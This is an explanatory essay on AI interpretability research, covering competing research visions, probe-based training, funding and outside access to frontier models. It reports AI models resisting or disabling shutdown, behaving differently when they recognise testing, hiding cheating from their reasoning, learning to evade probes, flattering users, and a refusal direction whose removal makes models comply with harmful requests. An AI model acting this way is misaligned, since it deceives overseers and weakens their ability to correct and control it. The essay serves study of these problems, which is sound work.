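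Each project now has a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a goal that would matter for safety, and the proxy task is a test on current models that tracks progress towards it. For example, the goal might be to stop future models from behaving differently during tests. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning. They can also explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a proxy task that shows whether they have found anything real.

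The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent, but it rose to about 8 per cent when the researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. They did this with a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years working on, did no better.

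In another example, researchers correctly predicted how a model would respond to a new prompt from its outputs alone, without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. The researchers predicted that a clearer instruction would help, and when they told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The explanation may not apply to other models, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

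Proxy tasks can mislead researchers. DeepMind's researchers imagine a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could do well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people more subtly. They advise researchers to keep asking how success on the task could fail to bring them closer to the goal. But nobody can check this fully until the future models exist, so pragmatic research has the same weakness as outside testing: both depend on new cases resembling the ones tested.

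One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this way of choosing projects would steer people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. DeepMind's researchers grant that undirected work may produce the most important insights, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They think the field already does too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most. They want ambitious work to continue, but they want researchers to judge it by its results on practical tasks.

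### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious aim in the same month, giving his personal view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals only a little, so the programmer can easily be misled. A proper debugger shows the program's internal state and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to help similarly when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model might be either honest or scheming.

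His other reason is that if developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working on future models. Someone who understands the mechanism has a better chance of seeing which changes to a model would break the method, or at least of getting a warning.

Gao answers the common complaint that the ambitious aim is too vague to measure by pointing to demanding tests that researchers are nowhere near passing. One test is to write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanations to predict the features' activity, and put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones. If the explanations are good enough, the model should perform as well as before. He writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to start with easier ones and work up.

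He also points to progress since 2022, when researchers explained how a language model completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it left the MLPs unexplained. The circuits in weight-sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons to perform tasks of roughly similar complexity. The comparison favors the newer work, because Gao and his colleagues trained their models to be readable, whereas the earlier team studied an ordinary model. Next, he hopes for a readable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Such a model might show researchers how to make a readable GPT-2.

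A reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could overturn the answer. The reader asked how the aim of ambitious researchers differs from the pragmatic one if they would settle for well-supported answers. The objection is strongest against claims that a model will never do something. A forecaster who only wants to know what a model will probably do can accept some hidden structure if it rarely affects the model's behavior.

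### Whether mechanisms are the right level

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, appeared seven months before these two essays. It argues that large neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts that interact weakly, and that scientists usually understand such systems through their higher-level properties. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere.

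The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can easily grasp might fit in a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress a model that much without losing most of what it does. The explanation would first leave out the unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where many of the risks lie.

They also think the field has a poor record. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision, but in 2020 researchers found that setting some of the classifier's layers to random values hardly changed the maps. In 2021, others found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but with a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion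 weights, did one task. The parts they had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would scale down mechanistic research and put more effort into representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and adjusts them, for example to make a model more honest. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

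Potts (2025), a professor at Stanford, responds in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* to the general argument that neural networks are too complex to understand, though he doesn't name Hendrycks and Hiscott. He argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding, because people built the networks and they are closed, deterministic systems. He also lists cases in which studying a network's internals led to better designs. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* also rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, and cites the interpretable circuits and orderly structure that researchers have already found.

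The argument from compression is also weaker than it seems. A telephone directory contains far too many numbers to summarise in a paragraph, but one sentence can explain how to look someone up. Much of a model's size may likewise be used to store facts, and the mechanism that determines whether it deceives someone could be much smaller, though nobody knows whether it is. The point about unusual cases is a good one, but it applies equally to representation engineering, because describing a model by a few broad patterns also leaves out exceptions.

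In August 2025, Potts conceded that he could not name a clear success for interpretability in AI safety. When GPT-4o became too flattering that year, people noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when such testing started to fail.

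Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 provided a better example a month later. But the researchers used a direction spread across many neurons, much like the tools Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. When DeepMind changed its strategy, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He and DeepMind's team now agree on much in practice, though DeepMind's researchers still consider complete reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for part of the field.

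### Anthropic's 2027 target

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hoped for a method like a brain scan that would be very likely to reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again to see whether the changes had worked. This goal is practical, but detecting most faults, including kinds that nobody has thought of, would require broad knowledge of the model's internals.

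Amodei also writes in the essay that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The earlier target of 2027 may be for a less complete method. It may also reflect when he thought people would need one, since he expected that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

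It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the target. The essay doesn't define "reliably" or "most", and "by 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end. Researchers can calculate a detection rate only for problems they have planted, as in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, where internal tools did no better than good prompting. Anthropic's 2026 system cards do show progress, because they describe particular problems that internal evidence helped to find or explain. But a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the tools missed, so it can't establish that they detect most of them.

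In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), a team lead at Google DeepMind considers the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards experimental and doesn't think the company's safety case depends on them. He also writes that he doesn't trust any lie detector.

### Using interpretability to shape training

Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, wants to use evidence from inside a model while the model is still learning. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares ordinary training to selective breeding, in which developers choose the data, see what kind of model they get, and try again. Goodfire wants something closer to genetic engineering, with control over what a model learns from each example.

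Suppose developers train a model on correct solutions to maths problems, all written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire first calculates how strongly an example bears on each feature in a sparse autoencoder:

score(i) = average over tokens t of fᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t))

Here fᵢ(t) is the strength of feature i at token t, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The gradient, g(t), shows how small changes to the activations at that token would change the loss. A large score, positive or negative, means that training on the example would push strongly on that feature. Some features with large scores might have labels related to arithmetic, and others to pirates. A developer could then let the model learn about arithmetic from the example but not about pirates.

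Simply deleting the pirate directions from each training update doesn't work, because training on the data still reinforces pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says its algorithms avoid this problem but can so far shape only fairly simple behaviour. Developers could also easily prevent the pirate talk in other ways, such as by rewriting the solutions in plain English. The method would be more valuable for lessons that developers don't notice in the data, like those behind emergent misalignment. Developers could use the labels to predict what a model is about to learn, then test the prediction by letting training continue.

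Many safety researchers object that training against a measuring tool can make the tool unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects a lie, it may learn to hide its lies from the probe, much as OpenAI's model learned to leave its cheating out of its written reasoning. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* calls this the classic case of "The Most Forbidden Technique". It notes that Goodfire plans to choose which parts of an update to apply, which is different from penalising bad thoughts, but leaves open whether this difference is enough to avoid the problem.

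Goodfire's best evidence that it can avoid the problem comes from work on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The researchers rewarded a model using a hallucination probe that they ran on a frozen copy of the original model. Training could not change the copy's activations, so it did not directly reward the model for changing its own to evade the probe. Goodfire reports that hallucinations became less common over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. This is encouraging, but a model has no obvious reason to conceal its hallucinations, and one with a hidden aim might behave differently.

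Goodfire also suggests using separate tools for training and testing. Developers would use faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to guide training and keep slower ones, such as agents that investigate a model at length, for a check before release. It admits that this is hypothetical and that tools based on the same assumptions could fail together.

The DeepMind author supports research on methods that train on a model's internals because nobody knows how easily they would damage other tools. He argues that developers already train models to produce good-looking behaviour, so it would be odd to forbid training on internals without evidence that it is worse. He worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe, since these might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. A reader replied that internals are valuable because they are the last thing left to check, and that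 developers who have trained on a model's behaviour, written reasoning and activations have no independent evidence about it. The reader also expected companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it caused concealment. On that view, researchers ought to study the side effects before the methods are ready to use.

### Six research programmes

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations and rate each one's robustness to a deceptive model:

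| Orientation | What it counts as success | Expected to pay off | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Good results on proxy tasks | Short term | Medium |
| Ambitious | Accurate explanations from which people can predict a part's activity | Long term | High |
| Developmental | Measurable stages in training that match the formation of mechanisms | Long term | Unknown |
| Across time | Accurate forecasts, and effective changes to training | Medium term | Unknown |
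| Introspective | Agreement between a model's reports about itself and its real mechanisms | Medium term | Low |
| Automated | Wide coverage with accurate results | Short term | Low |

These ratings are the survey's judgements. The "high" for ambitious work must refer to the complete explanations researchers hope to produce, since nobody has one for a large model. The categories also overlap. For instance, Goodfire's plan has a practical purpose but changes what happens during training.

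Developmental researchers study how mechanisms form. One of their tools, the local learning coefficient, estimates a network's effective complexity at a given point in training. Two networks with the same loss can have different coefficients. A sudden change in the coefficient may mark the start of a new stage, perhaps like the one in which the adding transformer built its algorithm. These researchers mainly want to explain such changes.

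Researchers who study interpretability across time have a more practical goal. They want to estimate a model's important properties before training ends, find out when and why it starts to go wrong, and intervene. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which activations measured before a round of extra training predicted how well-aligned models would be afterwards. Another team removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted learning the subject through 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of such text. That result came from controlling what the models learned and didn't require understanding how they worked. This programme comes closest to treating prediction as the goal, but it requires copies of a model from different stages of training, which are hard for outsiders to get.

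Researchers who study introspection train models to report on their own workings. Some models trained this way have accurately reported hidden aims that researchers gave them. If a model reports that a feature led to its answer, researchers can suppress the feature and see whether the answer changes, but they can't rely on a model's report that it has no hidden aims. Researchers in automated interpretability want software to do most of the analysis. Barez and colleagues suggest that people check a random sample, perhaps 5 per cent, of the explanations the software produces, because a program can repeat the same mistake across millions of features.

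The field as a whole therefore still seeks understanding, but several of its programmes could succeed without much of it. Nobody has a good count of the researchers in each. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability, and Wiblin says that hundreds work on mechanistic interpretability, but the two figures are based on different definitions. DeepMind's researchers have the impression that most of the field does not take the pragmatic approach, but find it hard to tell how many people are really trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

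### Predictions that could fail

Both pragmatic and ambitious researchers say they want claims that an experiment could refute. DeepMind's researchers accept a very simple kind of proxy task, in which someone uses a hypothesis to predict the effect of an intervention, then tests the prediction. For example, they had proposed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it did.

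They predicted that probes built from sparse autoencoder features would do better on unfamiliar prompts. This was wrong, which helped persuade them to change direction. They think they would have found this out sooner if they hadn't spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, because that accuracy couldn't show whether the features were useful.

Some proxy tasks are less strict tests. DeepMind's researchers allow people to choose the task after making a discovery. This suits exploratory work, but it lets a researcher pick a task on which her idea succeeds. Lindsey's team at Anthropic likewise uses objective tasks mostly as a final check. A prediction recorded before anyone had chosen a convenient test would be stronger evidence.

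Many of the field's confirmed predictions, including those about the refusal direction and the Dallas prompt, also concern what happens when researchers change a model's internals. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the unaltered model will do. Correctly predicting the effects of changes is some evidence that researchers can predict this too, but the experiments on unfamiliar inputs show that such evidence can be unreliable.

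Nobody appears to have counted how many interpretability papers state a prediction in advance, how many of those predictions concern ordinary behaviour on new inputs, or how many fail. Barez and colleagues mention several recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims, which suggests that such claims are not yet routine. Gao partly blames incentives. A circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an earlier one that passed an easier test, so researchers have little reason to do the extra work.

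## Whether the work has enough money, people and political support

Whether interpretability gets enough support depends on the standard people use. They might compare spending on it with spending on making AI more capable, or ask whether the research is on course to succeed by a certain date. A donor with a fixed budget for AI safety has the narrower question of whether another million dollars would do more good in interpretability than in, say, behavioural testing.

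These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a field gets one dollar for every thousand that companies spend on making AI more capable, and its main problem will take ten years to solve however many people work on it. The field looks underfunded by the first comparison. But if powerful AI is five years away, it will finish too late even with more money, so the donor should spend her million on something else. Now suppose another field gets the same share, but 50 more researchers would halve the time it needs. The donor should probably support that one. A small share of spending is therefore weak evidence that spending should rise.

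### The money that can be counted

Investors have put far more into Goodfire than the best-known grant programmes have offered the whole field. The company raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Torrence, a Bloomberg reporter, put the company's total funding at $209 million. The valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, so it is a poor measure of how much Goodfire can spend on research. Some of the $209 million pays for developing its commercial software.

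OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a startup that studies how AI models work internally, for more than $5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of the same story, adds that Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. The acquisition didn't go ahead, so it brought no money into the field, but OpenAI's interest suggests that at least one large developer sees commercial value in studying models' internals. Anthropic invested only $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, a fiftieth of that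 year's funding round.

Charities and governments mostly pay for interpretability through wider programmes. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, several of which involved models' internals. Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports research on the science of AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which combines money from governments, companies and charities. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service based at Northeastern University that lets researchers read and change the activations of large open models on shared machines.

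| Programme | Amount announced | Date | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's call for proposals | about $40 million | February 2025 | Technical safety research in 21 areas |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme | $10 million | February 2025 | 27 projects in safety science |
| Alignment Project | £15 million, later £27 million | July 2025, February 2026 | Alignment research of many kinds |
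| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | May 2024 | A service for studying open models' internals |

Only the last of these is wholly for interpretability. The amounts cover different periods, and adding them could count some money twice, because Schmidt Sciences also supports the Alignment Project. Funders may have made other grants since these announcements.

The biggest gap in these figures is spending inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None of them appears to publish a regular count of its interpretability staff, and outside estimates of the field's size range from dozens to hundreds of people, depending on whom they include. The missing amount could be large. As a rough illustration, if 500 people worldwide worked on interpretability and each cost $1 million a year in salary and computing, the total would be $500 million a year, more than twice what Goodfire has raised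 in total.

Counts of research papers avoid some of these problems. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that about 2 per cent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. Interpretability is only one part of safety research, though, and the count stops before most of the work on large language models. It also counts a short workshop paper the same as one that took a large team two years.

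### The comparison with data centres

Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports the four companies' capital spending plans after their first-quarter results. The planned $725 billion is 77 per cent more than in 2025 and comes to about $83 million an hour. At that rate, it would take the companies two and a half hours to spend as much as Goodfire has ever raised. The imagined $500 million a year for 500 researchers would be about 0.07 per cent of the total. If that estimate were ten times too low, the share would be less than 1 per cent.

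This comparison is crude. The $725 billion pays for buildings and machines that will last for years, while research budgets go mostly on salaries and a year's computing. Many of the machines serve cloud customers, search engines and advertising, and some will run safety research. The total leaves out what OpenAI and Anthropic spend directly, but it includes data centres they rent.

Understanding something also needn't cost as much as building it. A city that spends $1 billion on a bridge doesn't have to spend another billion inspecting it. A fairer comparison would be between the staff and computing power one developer devotes to interpretability and what it devotes to the rest of its research. Even then, the right share for interpretability would depend on what the extra work achieved.

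### What governments have promised

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House came close to endorsing the argument for interpretability. It wrote that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, which makes their behaviour hard to predict and the systems therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) together with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also wanted these subjects to have priority in the next national plan for AI research, but it did not attach a budget.

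A programme that fits this description appeared about a year later. According to Black Engineer's *All AI News and AI Intelligence*, DARPA and the NSF set up AI Forge, working closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to make AI more predictable in high-stakes settings, understandable to its operators and secure. They asked universities to describe by 22 June 2026 what research they could contribute, a step agencies usually take before they invite proposals. Black Engineer's account gives no budget, and there was still no public sign of how much the programme would spend on interpretability.

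DARPA started another programme, CLARA, in February 2026. It aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can follow and check a system's logic (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). CLARA's researchers would build new systems of this kind rather than explain the language models already in use. If CLARA succeeded, it would make some AI more predictable without advancing most of the research that interpretability's supporters want to fund.

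American support for basic science may shrink. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the NSF had about $8.8 billion in each of the 2025 and 2026 financial years, but that the president asked Congress for only $4.0 billion for 2027. Congress makes the final decision. A cut of that size would especially threaten interpretability research, because the NSF pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric and is one of the agencies behind AI Forge. The NSF also lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*.

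Other announced funding is mostly for using AI rather than for interpretability. Using AI to study proteins, for example, can advance biology without teaching anyone how the AI works. The $293 million in Liu's title is for applying AI to problems in manufacturing, biotechnology, nuclear energy and other fields. In July 2026, the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, while the White House's senior science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

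The British government's programme is smaller but further along. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project's first grants, to about 60 projects. The projects cover many approaches to alignment, so the total again doesn't show how much went to interpretability.

Interpretability has an unusual political advantage because it appeals both to people who want to speed up the use of AI and to people who fear it. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* bases its case for funding largely on adoption. It cites a national commission's warning that AI systems which seem unreliable will "stall out", because officials won't buy them and operators won't trust them. This may help explain why a White House plan devoted mainly to faster development includes interpretability. But a military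 buyer who wants a dependable targeting system may not care much whether a chatbot has hidden aims, so this kind of support could pay for research other than what safety researchers consider most urgent.

### The time left

In April 2025, Amodei estimated that reliable interpretability was 5 to 10 years away, but that extremely powerful AI might be only one or two years away. By those estimates, the field looks badly behind. To be ready by the end of 2027, it would have to advance roughly two to four times as fast as he expected.

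More money might provide some of that speed, though doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the rate of discovery. Amodei also supports limiting exports of advanced chips to China, partly because he thinks the limits could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use some of that time to make interpretability more reliable before building the most powerful systems. That depends on the leading companies slowing down when they are ahead. He expects rivalry would make any slowdown essentially impossible if America and China reached powerful AI at the same time.

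Whether the field seems to have enough support also depends on how quickly someone expects AI and the field itself to advance. Someone who expects powerful AI in the 2040s could accept Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years and conclude that the field has plenty of time. Yudkowsky and Soares want far more money for the field but think it has barely begun, so they would consider doubling its pace far from enough. People who agree that the field should have more money can therefore still disagree about whether the money would solve the problem.

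### The case for neglect and the case against

In June 2026 Horvitz and West warned, as Amodei has, that the field is neglected. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and expect the gap to widen if models keep growing faster than the methods for studying them. On this view, a steady budget would leave researchers further behind each year.

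Private companies may also underfund the parts of the field that matter most for safety. Customers will pay for a tool that helps them find out why their model makes mistakes. They have less reason to pay for evidence that a popular method doesn't work, or for a slow study of whether explanations predict behaviour, since everyone else would get the results free. A developer may prefer not to pay for an audit that could delay its next release. So this kind of research could be short of money even though Goodfire has succeeded with investors.

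On the opposing side, Barez and colleagues warn that because safety researchers and donors can't do everything, heavy investment in mechanistic interpretability could delay behavioural safeguards, safety training and better control of the software around a model. All of these might reduce risk sooner. They also criticise what they call the "complete understanding" trap, in which developers hold back useful systems until someone can explain them fully. That would postpone both the benefits and the lessons of real use. They would generally let developers release systems that meet strict practical standards, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

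The field's record, which Hendrycks and Hiscott criticised in AI Frontiers, gives this case some support. In AuditBench, the best ways of prompting a model beat the tools that examine its internals, and OpenAI could have corrected most of its worst forecasting error by making its simulations more like real use. A donor who wanted better predictions next year might reasonably pay for more realistic simulations first.

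But results with present tools are a poor guide to the value of research meant to produce better ones. If funders waited for internal methods to beat outside testing before paying to develop them, they might never find out whether the methods could. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed that internal access can correct a mistake that more testing of the same kind would repeat. Barez and colleagues themselves treat diverted resources as a long-term risk, and think false confidence from partial explanations is already a problem.

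The trade-off is also harder for some funders than for others. A charity with $40 million for safety research has to choose between projects, but a company that can spend billions on data centres could pay for both interpretability and behavioural testing. Opportunity cost is therefore a good reason for charities to be selective, but a weak reason for a large developer to spend little on either.

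Barez and colleagues want investors to estimate how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere, but nobody appears to have published a convincing estimate. Without one, the claims that the field is underfunded at the margin and that it takes too large a share of safety effort both rest mainly on judgement.

### Access to the most capable models

Even with plenty of money, outside researchers couldn't study the internals of the leading American developers' best models. They would need a model's weights, or at least a way to read and change its activations, and the developers don't give outsiders either. Outsiders can study open models, some of them very large. IBTimes UK reports that Goodfire has extracted activations from a model with a trillion weights. But a mechanism found in an open model may work differently in GPT-6 or Claude, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

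Political pressure has led to slightly more access for outside researchers. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators access like that of its employees. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Goodfire and with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three research organisations that test AI for safety risks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they can use unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and talk to the researchers responsible. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's staff will work inside the company and analyse models' internals during training, which outsiders have rarely been able to do.

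Critics doubt that this amounts to what Altman promised. OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' copy of a report by the American broadcaster NPR. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that such arrangements have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

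The rules on publication are more generous in some respects. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Mowshowitz quotes its account of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If OpenAI employees tell Apollo something it can't confirm independently, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that evidence was missing but not what it was.

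Goodfire is in an awkward position because its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, it sells interpretability to AI developers, and OpenAI recently considered buying it. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, is also an investor in Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Even so, the arrangement looks more like skilled help with debugging than an independent check. It could still produce valuable science, particularly if Goodfire records its predictions of a model's behavior before training finishes and publishes the failed predictions along with the successful ones.

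### Computing power and trained people

Computing costs rise steeply with the size of the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that tracing circuits in a model with 9 billion weights would take 3,800 hours on a high-end chip. If the chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the total would be about $11,000, which many universities could afford.

For a model with a trillion weights, the cost would be about $1.3 million if the hours grew in proportion to the number of weights. It would be about $100 million if the hours grew as steeply as they do between the team's estimates for models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Two estimates are far too few for a reliable forecast, but the range shows why the same project could be manageable for a large company and impossible for a university. Barez and colleagues call the project currently intractable for the most advanced models.

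Public agencies don't expect to close this gap. Ellen Zegura, who leads computer science at the NSF, told a public meeting that the agency would be "priced out" of the most powerful computing. She hopes to give many researchers access to the next level down, since an idea that works there might attract support for a larger test. The National Deep Inference Fabric similarly lets researchers share the cost of running large models. Amodei points out that many parts of interpretability don't need huge computers, and the work on small networks supports this.

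People may be harder to find than machines. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will probably finish in the early 2030s, in time for Amodei's longer estimate but not for his target of 2027. Amodei suggests recruiting neuroscientists, who already know how to study complicated networks and would find artificial ones much easier to measure. In the short run, though, a new employer may hire its experts mostly from existing teams, which doesn't increase the number of people in the field. Cammarata, for example, worked on interpretability at OpenAI before he joined Goodfire.

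The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that the work can quickly become too much for the people available. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More time and staff would have helped, but he also thought researchers lacked good methods for understanding what large groups of agents are doing.

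### The missing figures

The dispute would be easier to settle if developers published how many people they employ in interpretability and what share of their research computing those people use. It would also help if grant-makers reported interpretability spending separately from other safety spending, and distinguished studies that test predictions from those that only describe a model's parts. These figures wouldn't show what additional funding achieves. To measure that, a funder could adapt Chan's prediction evaluation to an unreleased model and give equal budgets to two teams, only one of which has access to the model's internals.
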